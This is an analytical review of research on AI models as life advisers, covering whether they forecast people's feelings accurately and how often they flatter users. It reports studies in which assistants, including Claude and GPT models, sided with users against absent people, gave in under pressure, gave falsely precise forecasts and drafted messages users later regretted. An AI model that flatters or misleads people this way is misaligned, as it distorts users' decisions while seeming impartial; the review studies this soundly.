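Jhang ran 45 tests of effects he had specified in advance, and 11 came out in the predicted direction. Only one was larger than the minimum he had set for an effect to matter, and that was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking the model for weights as well as several estimates raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for weights rather than from the averaging.

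Five estimates in one response aren't like the opinions of five people, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang's tasks had calculable answers or concerned probabilities, so his results may not apply to predictions of feelings. But a user who asks for five happiness forecasts has no good reason to expect their average to be more accurate than a single forecast.

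### Why agreeing with people isn't enough

Models are good at matching people's emotional reactions. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had five models rate words and pictures that people had already rated. The models' average happiness ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 to 0.91. The models agreed less with people on how arousing the items were, and their ratings varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* compares GPT-4 with 519 people on 48 scales and reports high accuracy for both videos and images.

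The people in these studies rated the pictures or videos while looking at them, so they were reporting a feeling rather than predicting one. A model that matches their ratings can estimate how a sad film affects people while they watch it, but may not be able to estimate how often they will think about it a month later. People already predict the intensity of a feeling quite well, so this agreement is least informative about the judgements they find hardest.

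A model that matches people's forecasts could be worse than it looks, because its error has two parts:

model's error = (model's forecast − people's forecast) + (people's forecast − later feeling)

In the study by Moeck and colleagues, people's forecasts of negative feeling for the coming week were 16 points too high. A model that matched those forecasts perfectly would make the same error. This error may not show up in a correlation, because a model that overestimated everyone's feelings by exactly 16 points would still correlate perfectly with what they felt.

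Post-training could preserve impact bias. Raters judge a forecast before the outcome is known, so they can judge only whether it sounds right. If they overestimate how long a breakup hurts, they may prefer forecasts that overestimate it too.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a study of preferences for whole lives, has the same difficulty. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships, hobbies and death, and varied in details such as income and lifespan. Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two-thirds of the time, and the researchers estimate that it identified the majority's true preference in 86–92% of pairs.

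GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice better than another stranger did, partly because its answers were less erratic than people's. But nobody lived the lives in the stories, so the study couldn't check whether the choices would have made people happy. If most Americans overrate how much sunshine affects happiness, a model that predicts their choices will reproduce that error. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model recovers what people value or repeats their systematic biases.

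The model also had a bias that it can't have copied from these people. When it answered without reasoning first, the order of the two stories affected its choice about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Reasoning first brought the effect much closer to the human one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models can also exaggerate partly true beliefs, such as those about the effects of unemployment and poor health on life satisfaction.

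### Forecasts checked against later feelings

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a language model's forecasts with the feelings people reported after a specific life event, such as a move or a separation. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether models share the impact bias.

The closest test concerns everyday mood. Teams in a research competition used short texts in which US service workers described how they felt, along with the workers' ratings of their mood at the time. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) gave these texts to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The model was good at judging a writer's current mood, with correlations of up to 0.66 between its estimates and the writers' ratings of how pleasant they felt.

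The model did less well at predicting how the rating would change next. Its best prompt reached a correlation of 0.47, while a simple formula using only the person's last rating reached 0.52. The model's average error was slightly smaller than the formula's, so the two were close overall. The best method was a small neural network that used people's recent ratings and not their texts.

The formula probably works because unusual moods tend not to last. Someone who has just given the lowest possible rating can only stay there or improve. An assistant that reads a vivid account of a terrible day might give too much weight to the account and too little to the fact that most people feel better by the next day. That would closely resemble focalism, but the study didn't examine why the model made its errors or collect the workers' forecasts of their own moods.

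### A test that could settle the question

A decisive study would recruit people who expect to move, change jobs or separate within the next year, and ask about their circumstances, life satisfaction and everyday mood. Each person would predict their life satisfaction and general mood at set times after the event. A model would receive the same information and predict the same outcomes. Later, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions, worded identically, and measure mood several times a day for a week.

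To detect focalism, the researchers would vary how much they tell the model about the rest of the person's life. One prompt would describe only the event. Another would add ordinary details, such as a weekly swimming class, a long commute and a sister who phones on Sundays. A third would add the same amount of irrelevant text, because prompt length alone might change the forecast. Half of the people would describe an ordinary week before making their own predictions.

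The details would need to be chosen carefully, because some carry real information about the outcome. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, changing one sentence of background from unfavourable to favourable moved GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points, and a sentence about a founder's business experience ought to change a forecast. A swimming class that the accountant could attend in either city should have much less effect on her forecast. If mentioning the class makes the predicted loneliness much milder and brings the forecast closer to what people later report, the original forecast probably reflected focalism.

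In a hypothetical example, people predict that their life satisfaction will be 1.0 points lower a year after a separation than before it, but it is actually 0.4 points lower. The three possibilities would produce different results in this case.

| What models mainly do | Predicted fall, event only | Predicted fall, with everyday details | Base model, event only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat people's beliefs | About 1.0 | Smaller, perhaps 0.6 | About 1.0 |
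| Correct people's errors | About 0.4 | About 0.4 | Could be either |
| Gain errors in post-training | Wrong in either direction, perhaps 0.1 | Could be either | Clearly different, perhaps 0.5 |

The researchers would also need forecasts for similar people who weren't expecting any such event. If a model predicts that everyone's satisfaction will rise by 0.3 points, its forecasts for people who separate will be too high for a reason unrelated to separation.

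Researchers could ask the model about moving and staying in separate conversations for some people and in the same conversation for others. Comparing the forecasts with people's later reports of their happiness would show which format is more accurate for the option each person took. To find out whether the model ranks the options correctly, researchers would need something like the American housing lottery, in which chance decides who gets help to move.

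The study would need about 700 people going through the same kind of event to have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.2 points, assuming the errors in individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, as in the earlier calculation.

A quicker version could use existing surveys such as the German panel, which contains people's five-year forecasts and their later satisfaction. But the panel's confidentiality rules forbid passing people's records to unauthorised outsiders, so Liu and colleagues ran an openly available model on university computers. Testing a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT would probably require new volunteers who agree to share their data. Models' training data may also include published results from the German panel, and models could do well by reproducing them.

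A new study avoids that problem but takes years, and by then developers will have replaced the models. If the researchers keep the profiles and later reports private, they can give the same profiles to newer models and score their forecasts straight away.

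## How do the user's own account and wishes shape the forecast?

Most of what an assistant knows about the accountant's life comes from what she types. She chooses which facts to mention, describes them as she sees them, and often reveals which answer she hopes for. Even a model with no biases of its own could therefore repeat her own biased forecast, and she may trust it more because it seems to come from an outsider.

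### An account written from one side

Suppose she writes on the evening of the row with her manager: "I've been offered a job that pays much better, my boss doesn't respect me and I feel stuck. Should I go?" All of this may be true, but she doesn't mention her friends, who live ten minutes away. If focalism makes her neglect them when she imagines the future, it will probably make her leave them out of her message too. An assistant that reasons perfectly from her message will then make the same mistake.

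Remembering earlier conversations helps only partly. Describing how young people use ChatGPT for life decisions, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "has the full context on every person in their life" (Fortune, 2025), but that context still comes from the users. If the accountant complains about her manager in ten conversations and never mentions the days when he is helpful, an assistant that remembers all ten has more evidence against him but still doesn't know his side.

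A question can also contain an assumption. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a widely used test of flattery in advice, gives the example of someone who asks how to become more fearless after almost being hit by a car. An adviser who offers tips accepts that the fear is a problem, when it may be reasonable and protective. Similarly, a user who asks "How do I stop feeling guilty about leaving my friends?" is treating the move as settled, but her guilt may be a sign of how much she would miss them.

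*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts warrant. An incomplete account is a separate problem, because it can mislead even a blunt assistant. Training an assistant to disagree more readily may reduce sycophancy, but it won't supply missing facts, such as friends the user never mentioned.

### Why an echo isn't a second opinion

People ask for advice partly because two opinions are usually better than one. Suppose the accountant's forecast of the difference between moving and staying is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in its errors, and the assistant's forecast is equally accurate. If she averages the two:

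error of the average = error of one forecast × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

Here *r* is the correlation between her errors and the assistant's. If their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the typical error falls from 0.5 to 0.35 points. If the assistant mostly repeats what she believes, *r* might be 0.9 and the error falls only to 0.49, but she will probably feel surer of the conclusion because she has heard it twice. If both overestimate how much the salary will matter, averaging won't remove that error.

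### How often Claude goes along with people

Anthropic's study of personal guidance began with a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then selected conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. This left about 38,000 conversations, or 6% of the filtered sample. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

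Another classifier assessed sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its view when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It rated Claude as sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures imply that about a third of all the sycophantic conversations were about relationships, and that the rate outside relationships was about 7%.

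In some of the relationship cases, Claude agreed that an absent person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Either response could easily distort a forecast. For example, someone who wrongly believes a colleague is in love with them will expect too much from leaving their partner.

People also argued with Claude more about relationships. They pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. Anthropic treats this as one reason for the high rate on relationships, but it can explain only a little. If relationship conversations differed from the rest only in how often people pushed back, their rate of sycophancy would be:

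0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 11%

The actual rate was 25%, so something else about these conversations must matter more. An obvious candidate is that the AI has only the user's account and not the partner's.

Anthropic based the invented training scenarios described earlier on the ways people push back. It then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new models had to continue each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate fell in other subjects too. Much else had changed between the two versions, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

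The company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers, and staff checked only a small subset by hand. Claude may accept the same kind of agreeable answer when grading that it tends to write, in which case the true rates would be higher. A copy of Claude also graded answers during training, so the new models may partly have learned to write answers that a Claude grader scores well. The difference between relationships and other subjects is more reliable than either percentage, provided the grader was equally strict about both.

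OpenAI has similar worries about ChatGPT. In November 2026, the New York Times described a company document that put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and reported that staff were worried about confident answers to unanswerable questions. For example, nobody could confidently answer "Will I be happier if I leave him?" from a few paragraphs by one of the two people involved. *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (Guyot, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their assistants can inflame tensions by giving overly categorical advice. The two companies may define advice differently, so the gap between 15% and 6% doesn't show that ChatGPT's users ask for advice more often.

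### Pressing the assistant to agree

In 2025, Cahyono and Subramanian tested whether pressure from users changes models' answers. After a model answered one of their 100 questions on a five-point scale from "No" to "Yes", they sent one of seven follow-ups. Some demanded a clear decision, others told the model it was wrong, and two asked it to agree with what the user wanted. When the user wanted to go ahead, most models moved towards yes. When the user didn't want to, almost all models moved towards no, with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's chat model shifting that way more than 70% of the time.

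The paper is inconsistent about OpenAI's o4-mini, one of these older models. In the results, o4-mini is the most stable model under every kind of pressure, but in the discussion it is the most likely to give in when a user demands a decision.

An assistant is sometimes right to move its advice towards the user's wishes. If someone asks whether to have a child and adds "I don't want to", the assistant has an excellent reason to move towards no. But a user's wish to put a whole inheritance into one investment gives the assistant almost no information about whether the investment is sound. Cahyono and Subramanian treat a shift towards the user's wishes as a sign of sycophancy in both cases.

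Cahyono and Subramanian's safety scores are also open to question. GPT-4o graded each model's free-form answers, using a scheme that rewarded open-ended questions and penalised telling the user what to do. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lowest, at 90% overall and 81% on breakups. It often lost marks for telling someone to leave a clearly abusive relationship or for arguing against a clearly unsound investment. Cahyono and Subramanian accept that the low score reflects a difference in philosophy rather than a tendency to give harmful advice, but they still call the direct answers less safe.

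One invented user has a partner who "physically hurt or sexually coerced" them. The case for leaving that partner rests on safety and needs no forecast of happiness. An assistant that only asks how the user feels leaves out that case, which is the most important thing it could tell them. The grading may have had another bias, since the three highest scores all went to OpenAI models and an OpenAI model awarded them.

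Weaker evidence suggests that some newer models also back down when questioned. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, sent 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and followed each answer with a short question such as "Are you sure?" Phrasing the problem as a statement, a question or a command made no consistent difference. Choi and colleagues conclude that what a user implies matters more than how they phrase it.

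Human raters found that, after the follow-up, GPT-5 Mini challenged users less often in all eight versions of the prompts and accepted their premises more often in seven. Gemini challenged users about as often as before, and accepted their premises more often in some versions and less often in others. Ratings by one AI model showed that acceptance of premises generally rose after the follow-up, while ratings by another showed that it generally fell, so the result is uncertain even for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

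### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

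The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated from the human rate of zero for the Reddit posts. The rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly opposed the action. For general advice, that left a median of only 885 of 3,027 replies per model, so a typical model usually took no clear side. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports the same pattern when the researchers counted the excluded replies in other ways. It also gives the test dates as March to August 2025, so the results apply to models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.

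Three experiments with 2,405 people examined the effects of agreement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Those given the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

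The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers also couldn't know who had been at fault in each conflict, so the people who felt less sure of themselves weren't necessarily closer to the truth.

In another of the experiments, an adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI rather than a person, but it affected their judgement just as much. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often called the agreeable chatbots "fair" or "honest". The accountant could likewise think that an assistant has weighed up both cities impartially when it has mostly rephrased her message.

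Developers who train models on users' ratings may make this worse, because people like agreement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In some of these, Claude called absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

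### The same dispute, told by the other person

An assistant that judges a dispute on its facts should reach the same verdict whoever describes it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether newer models do this. They presented each of 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum twice, once from the side of the person the community had cleared and once from the other person's side. A model counted as sycophantic if it told both people they weren't in the wrong.

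DeepSeek's model did so in 82% of disputes through the developer interface, but in only 43% through the consumer app. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app. Across all the kinds of sycophancy that Klem and Peters measured, the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic than the developer versions. Many studies test only the developer versions, so they may underestimate how sycophantic those three assistants are with ordinary users.

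Some of the other measures are debatable. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the ELEPHANT test, which Klem and Peters adapted, treats any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as evidence of sycophancy, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. An assistant can tell the accountant that her evening sounds miserable without agreeing that she should move. The comparison of two narrators avoids that problem, but the models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong, so a model that thought neither person was at fault would also count as sycophantic.

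### Facts, values and future feelings

The accountant might say, "Rents are lower there," "My career matters more to me than living near my friends," and "I'll be happier there." An assistant can check the first by looking up rents. The second states her priorities, which are hers to set, though the assistant can ask whether she has thought them through. The third is a forecast of her own happiness.

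Researchers can test agreement about facts quite cleanly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a method in which a model answers each question twice, once normally and once after the user suggests a wrong answer. Any extra errors in the second case come from the user's suggestion. The studies of advice mostly measured something else:

| Study | What counted as agreement | What it was mainly about |
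|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to be warm* | Adopting the user's wrong answer | Facts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing what the user did or planned to do | Values |
| Klem and Peters | Clearing both people in a dispute, accepting premises, softening criticism | Values, mixed with tone |
| Anthropic | Giving in, overpraising or failing to speak frankly | A mixture |
| Cahyono and Subramanian | Moving towards the choice the user wanted | A mixture |

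None of these studies separately measured whether an assistant adopts a user's forecast of their own feelings. Some of the conversations that Anthropic's classifier flagged probably included such a forecast. One of the company's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which implies that they won't regret it. But a model that gives in to a user about who was to blame for an argument won't necessarily give in about how they will feel in two years. It might give in more easily, because no one can prove the forecast wrong yet, or it might just say that the future is uncertain.

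Researchers could adapt the method for testing facts to test predictions about feelings. They would describe the accountant's situation to a model three times: once without the accountant's forecast, once with "I think I'd be much happier there" and once with "I think I'd be miserable there". They would then measure how much the model's prediction changed.

However, a user's forecast of their own feelings should still move the model's prediction somewhat, because it contains some information, unlike a wrong guess about a capital city. In the everyday study by Moeck and colleagues, when someone expected tomorrow to be 10 points worse than their usual day, it was about 2.5 points worse on average. A model with no other information would make good use of that person's forecast by lowering its prediction by 2.5 points, whereas lowering it by 10 would only repeat the forecast. The before-and-after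 study outlined in the previous section could show how much to adjust for a move or a separation.

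## What happens to people who follow AI advice?

A mistaken forecast does harm only if someone acts on it. The best evidence on how often people act on an assistant's advice, and how they feel afterwards, comes from a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that most people said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks later, they felt no better than people who had chatted to the same model about a hobby.

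### The UK trial

In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a subject, answered 16 questions about their situation, and then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight, the chatbot discussed the chosen subject, with every combination of three settings: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific and practical advice, and whether it was given the person's background and answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest.

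About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Access to personal information was the only setting that reliably affected this share, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers suggest that an assistant with a long memory of its user could have a larger effect, but they didn't test one. In a separate breakdown, the share was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall 75.6%, so the breakdown must count people differently.

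GPT-4o also rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each person's main piece of advice was. Career moves and major relationship decisions counted as highly consequential. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, and so did 62% of those who called their problem very severe. Luettgau and colleagues' best estimate was that people followed high-stakes advice slightly less often, though the range of uncertainty only just included no difference. This result doesn't fully support their conclusion that people rely on AI no less when more is at stake. A safer conclusion is that many people will act on an AI's advice about serious matters.

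All these figures depend on what people said they had done. Someone who only half remembered the advice, or wanted to please the researchers, could say yes without having changed anything. A yes could also cover anything from taking a daily walk to quitting a job. The researchers say that most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the trial doesn't show that three-quarters of people would follow a chatbot's advice to leave a partner.

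The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into one score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. One standard deviation on this kind of score is usually about 1 point, so the trial rules out all but a small average effect at follow-up.

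The comparison group had just spent 20 minutes on something they enjoyed, and the researchers think this lifted their mood for a while. The early gap may therefore mean only that talking about a problem cheered people up less, not that the advice upset them.

An average near zero could also hide that some people got much worse, so the researchers checked using short tests for depression and anxiety. In every group, about 6–8% of people got noticeably worse or crossed the threshold for a possible disorder, and the groups did not differ reliably.

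The trial is reassuring about a single conversation on an everyday problem, but it is weaker evidence about a user like the accountant. A second AI model screened every reply for harmful advice and had GPT-4o rewrite the ones it flagged. Without this filter, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer assistants may give better or worse advice. It also had no group that talked to a friend or thought the problem over alone, so it can't show whether the chatbot was better than either.

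The follow-up was also too short to judge a large decision. Three weeks after deciding to move, the accountant might still be working out her notice. In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, the estimated benefit of making an important change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero after two months but clear after six. Germans who separated took about five years to return to their earlier level of satisfaction. This trial could therefore have produced the same result whether the chatbot's advice about moving or separating was excellent or terrible.

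### Why the followers' improvement proves little

By the follow-up, people who had followed the personal advice had improved in wellbeing by 0.11 points more than people who hadn't. They also agreed more strongly that the advice had made them feel better, by about 1 point on a five-point scale. These differences are weak evidence that the advice worked, because similar ones appeared in the hobby group. There, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions improved by 0.17 points more than those who didn't, and the gap in how helpful they found the advice was almost identical.

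People chose whether to follow the advice, and those who did may have been about to improve anyway. Suppose 100 people get advice that has no effect, and half of them are ready to make changes in their lives and will feel better in three weeks whatever the chatbot's advice.

| | People | Number who follow the advice | Improvement, with or without the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to change | 50 | 45 | 0.30 |
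| Not ready to change | 50 | 30 | 0 |

Of the 75 people who follow the advice, 45 are ready to change, so the followers improve by 0.18 points on average. Only 5 of the 25 others are ready, so that group improves by an average of 0.06 points. The followers therefore improve by 0.12 points more, about the same gap as in the trial, even though the advice has no effect.

Luettgau and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and add that some people may say they followed the advice and felt better because they think the researchers expect it. The trial can't separate these possibilities from a real benefit. Unlike Levitt's study, which randomised advice with a coin toss, it randomised the kind of conversation people had but not what the chatbot recommended.

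### Asking AI to decide

Participants in the trial talked to a chatbot because the researchers asked them to. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked at what people ask of their own accord. They describe someone as using a model as an "oracle" when that person asks it to supply an interpretation, judgement, decision or script on a personal matter. The alternative is to ask for information or help that the person can use to reach their own conclusion. The accountant could ask either kind of question at each stage of her decision:

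| What she wants to do | Hands over the judgement | Keeps the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understand herself or others | "Why am I so restless in this job?" | "What are some common reasons for feeling restless at work?" |
| Judge a situation | "Would it be selfish to leave my friends?" | "How might different people see leaving friends for a job?" |
| Choose what to do | "Should I take the job?" | "How could I find out whether I'd like living there?" |
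| Write something | "Write my resignation letter." | "Make my resignation letter shorter." |

The typology groups predictions about the future with other assessments, so asking "Will I be happier there?" also counts as handing the judgement to the model. But the typology classifies how people ask, not what they do with the answer. The accountant could ask whether to take the job, disagree with the reply and stay where she is. An oracle question therefore shows that someone has invited the model to decide, which is weaker evidence of people following advice than the trial's reports that they did.

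The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort messages into these types. Its labels matched those of two human experts about as closely as the experts' labels matched each other. In two public collections of conversations, oracle questions made up more than 90% of the personal questions about how to understand or judge something, and about 45% of those about what to do.

One of the collections covers ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. Over that period, requests for interpretations and judgements grew as a share of personal questions, while requests for help comparing options fell. When measured as a share of all messages, only the growth in requests for interpretations was still reliable.

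Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 Americans sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose steadily over time, with a correlation of 0.80 between date and share, but the correlation does not measure how large the rise was. All 52 people already used AI regularly for personal matters, so the trend may differ among people who use it mainly for work.

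Many of these people misjudged what they most often asked AI. Before seeing an analysis of their messages, they ranked the eight types of question by how often they asked them. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent type, when guessing at random would have produced six or seven correct answers. Asking for a decision came fourth in their rankings but was the most common type in their messages. Asking for considerations on both sides came second in their rankings but was the second least common in their messages.

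After seeing the analysis, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought the amount was about right. Nineteen planned to rely less on AI as an oracle, but the researchers did not record whether they did so, or measure whether oracle use had harmed anyone. The researchers argue that it could weaken people's capacity to judge difficult situations for themselves. This is plausible, but their data cannot test it.

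Two experiments investigated possible causes. In the first, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. Oracle questions made up 20.0% of the messages to the AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed participant. This may be because people expect an AI to know the answer. But the supposed participant was an AI playing a human, and its style of reply may have invited fewer such questions.

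The second experiment used data from 1,015 people who had talked to a chatbot regularly for three weeks. People asked oracle questions in 5.4% of their messages to a flattering chatbot, 5.5% to a contradicting one, and 4.4% to a balanced one. If flattery were the main cause, the contradicting chatbot should have reduced such questions. The flattering and contradicting chatbots both took a definite side, which may have encouraged people to ask for verdicts. Oracle questions increased reliably over time only with the flattering chatbot, but the difference between its trend and the balanced chatbot's could easily be due to chance.

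### Approval now, regret later

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring consequences. They searched Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, and some of these included signs of what users had done with Claude's help.

Anthropic, which ran the study, gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them a false idea of how well they suit other work. It might lead them to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment they care about more. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out what motivates them, and they might send it unchanged.

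Most of the figures describe the potential for such harm, because a single conversation rarely shows someone's values or what happened afterwards. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these. Another copy of Claude made these ratings. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of the cases the researchers checked, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a "severe" case as "moderate" counted as close.

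Some of the distorted beliefs were about the future. The most common way Claude could distort someone's beliefs was by agreeing too readily. The next was false precision, which means giving a specific answer, such as "You'll be over him by the spring," to a question nobody can answer. The study doesn't report how many of these answers were forecasts of happiness.

In about 1 conversation in 5,600, the researchers also found evidence that the user had acted against their own values. Typically, people had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

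Users' ratings seem to change once they have acted. Users tended to approve of potentially harmful conversations, but they gave a thumbs-up less often than average to those with signs of a regretted action or value judgement. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards.

The gap in satisfaction is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. The ratings also come from different conversations, so they don't show the same person approving of advice and later changing their mind. People who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations more favourably than average, perhaps because they hadn't discovered the mistake.

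The study also can't show how often people regret following advice, because it could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation. If the accountant moved and was unhappy a year later, she probably wouldn't reopen the old chat to tell Claude. People who were glad they had followed its advice would have even less reason to return.

The findings suggest that immediate approval is a poor test of life advice. In a small test by Cheng and colleagues, 200 people preferred answers that settled a personal question for them. But when asked which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation, they preferred the less directive ones. A developer could therefore get opposite results from the same people by changing the question.

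In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users or in who leaves ratings.

### One error, many users

If the accountant asks her friends for advice, one may be too keen on the new city and another too worried about change. An AI model could make the same mistake for everyone who asks it a similar question.

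Suppose 1,000 people face her original choice, in which moving would lower their life satisfaction by 0.3 points, and each asks a different friend. If each friend has a 27% chance of ranking the options wrongly, like the unbiased assistant in that example, about 270 friends will wrongly recommend moving. If everyone instead asks the same AI model, which is as accurate as a friend but makes the same error for everyone, there is a 27% chance that it misleads all 1,000 people and a 73% chance that it misleads none.

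Each person's risk is 27% in both cases, so sharing an adviser doesn't by itself make the accountant's advice worse. But the mistakes now happen together. If the model overrates one city, many people may move there and push up the rents. Her friends will also be less useful as a check if they have all asked the same model. On the other hand, a developer who finds the error can correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible when 1,000 friends give the advice. These are arguments about what could happen, and the evidence so far covers only parts of them.

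Researchers have measured how similar the errors of different copies of a model are. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *N* equally accurate advisers:

number of independent advisers they are worth = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on 50 forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten copies are about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. If happiness forecasts were similarly correlated, asking about a move in ten new chats would add little to asking once.

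Switching to another company's assistant may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies.

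*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about world events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical for people. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how similarly the models reason, because each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither was biased towards yes or no.

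Kim and colleagues' comparison with random guessing has a similar weakness, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people might often choose the same one. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral way to decide whether models agree too much. The answer depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

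None of these studies measured errors in predicting how someone will feel, and the indirect evidence on whether models make similar errors is mixed. Eight of the nine post-trained models that Marks and Vollberg tested rated wins more intensely than equal losses, so models from different companies can share a tendency in how they judge feelings. But Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training shifted probability estimates in opposite directions in two families of models, which would make their errors less alike.

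Friends' errors aren't independent either. Students in both the Midwest and California wrongly expected Californians to be more satisfied, so ten of them would have made much the same mistake. A single model that corrected for this error could improve the advice millions of people get. Spiro found that the models' errors on different subjects resembled those human forecasters had made before ChatGPT existed. That suggests the models inherited human errors, but the comparison covered only five subjects.

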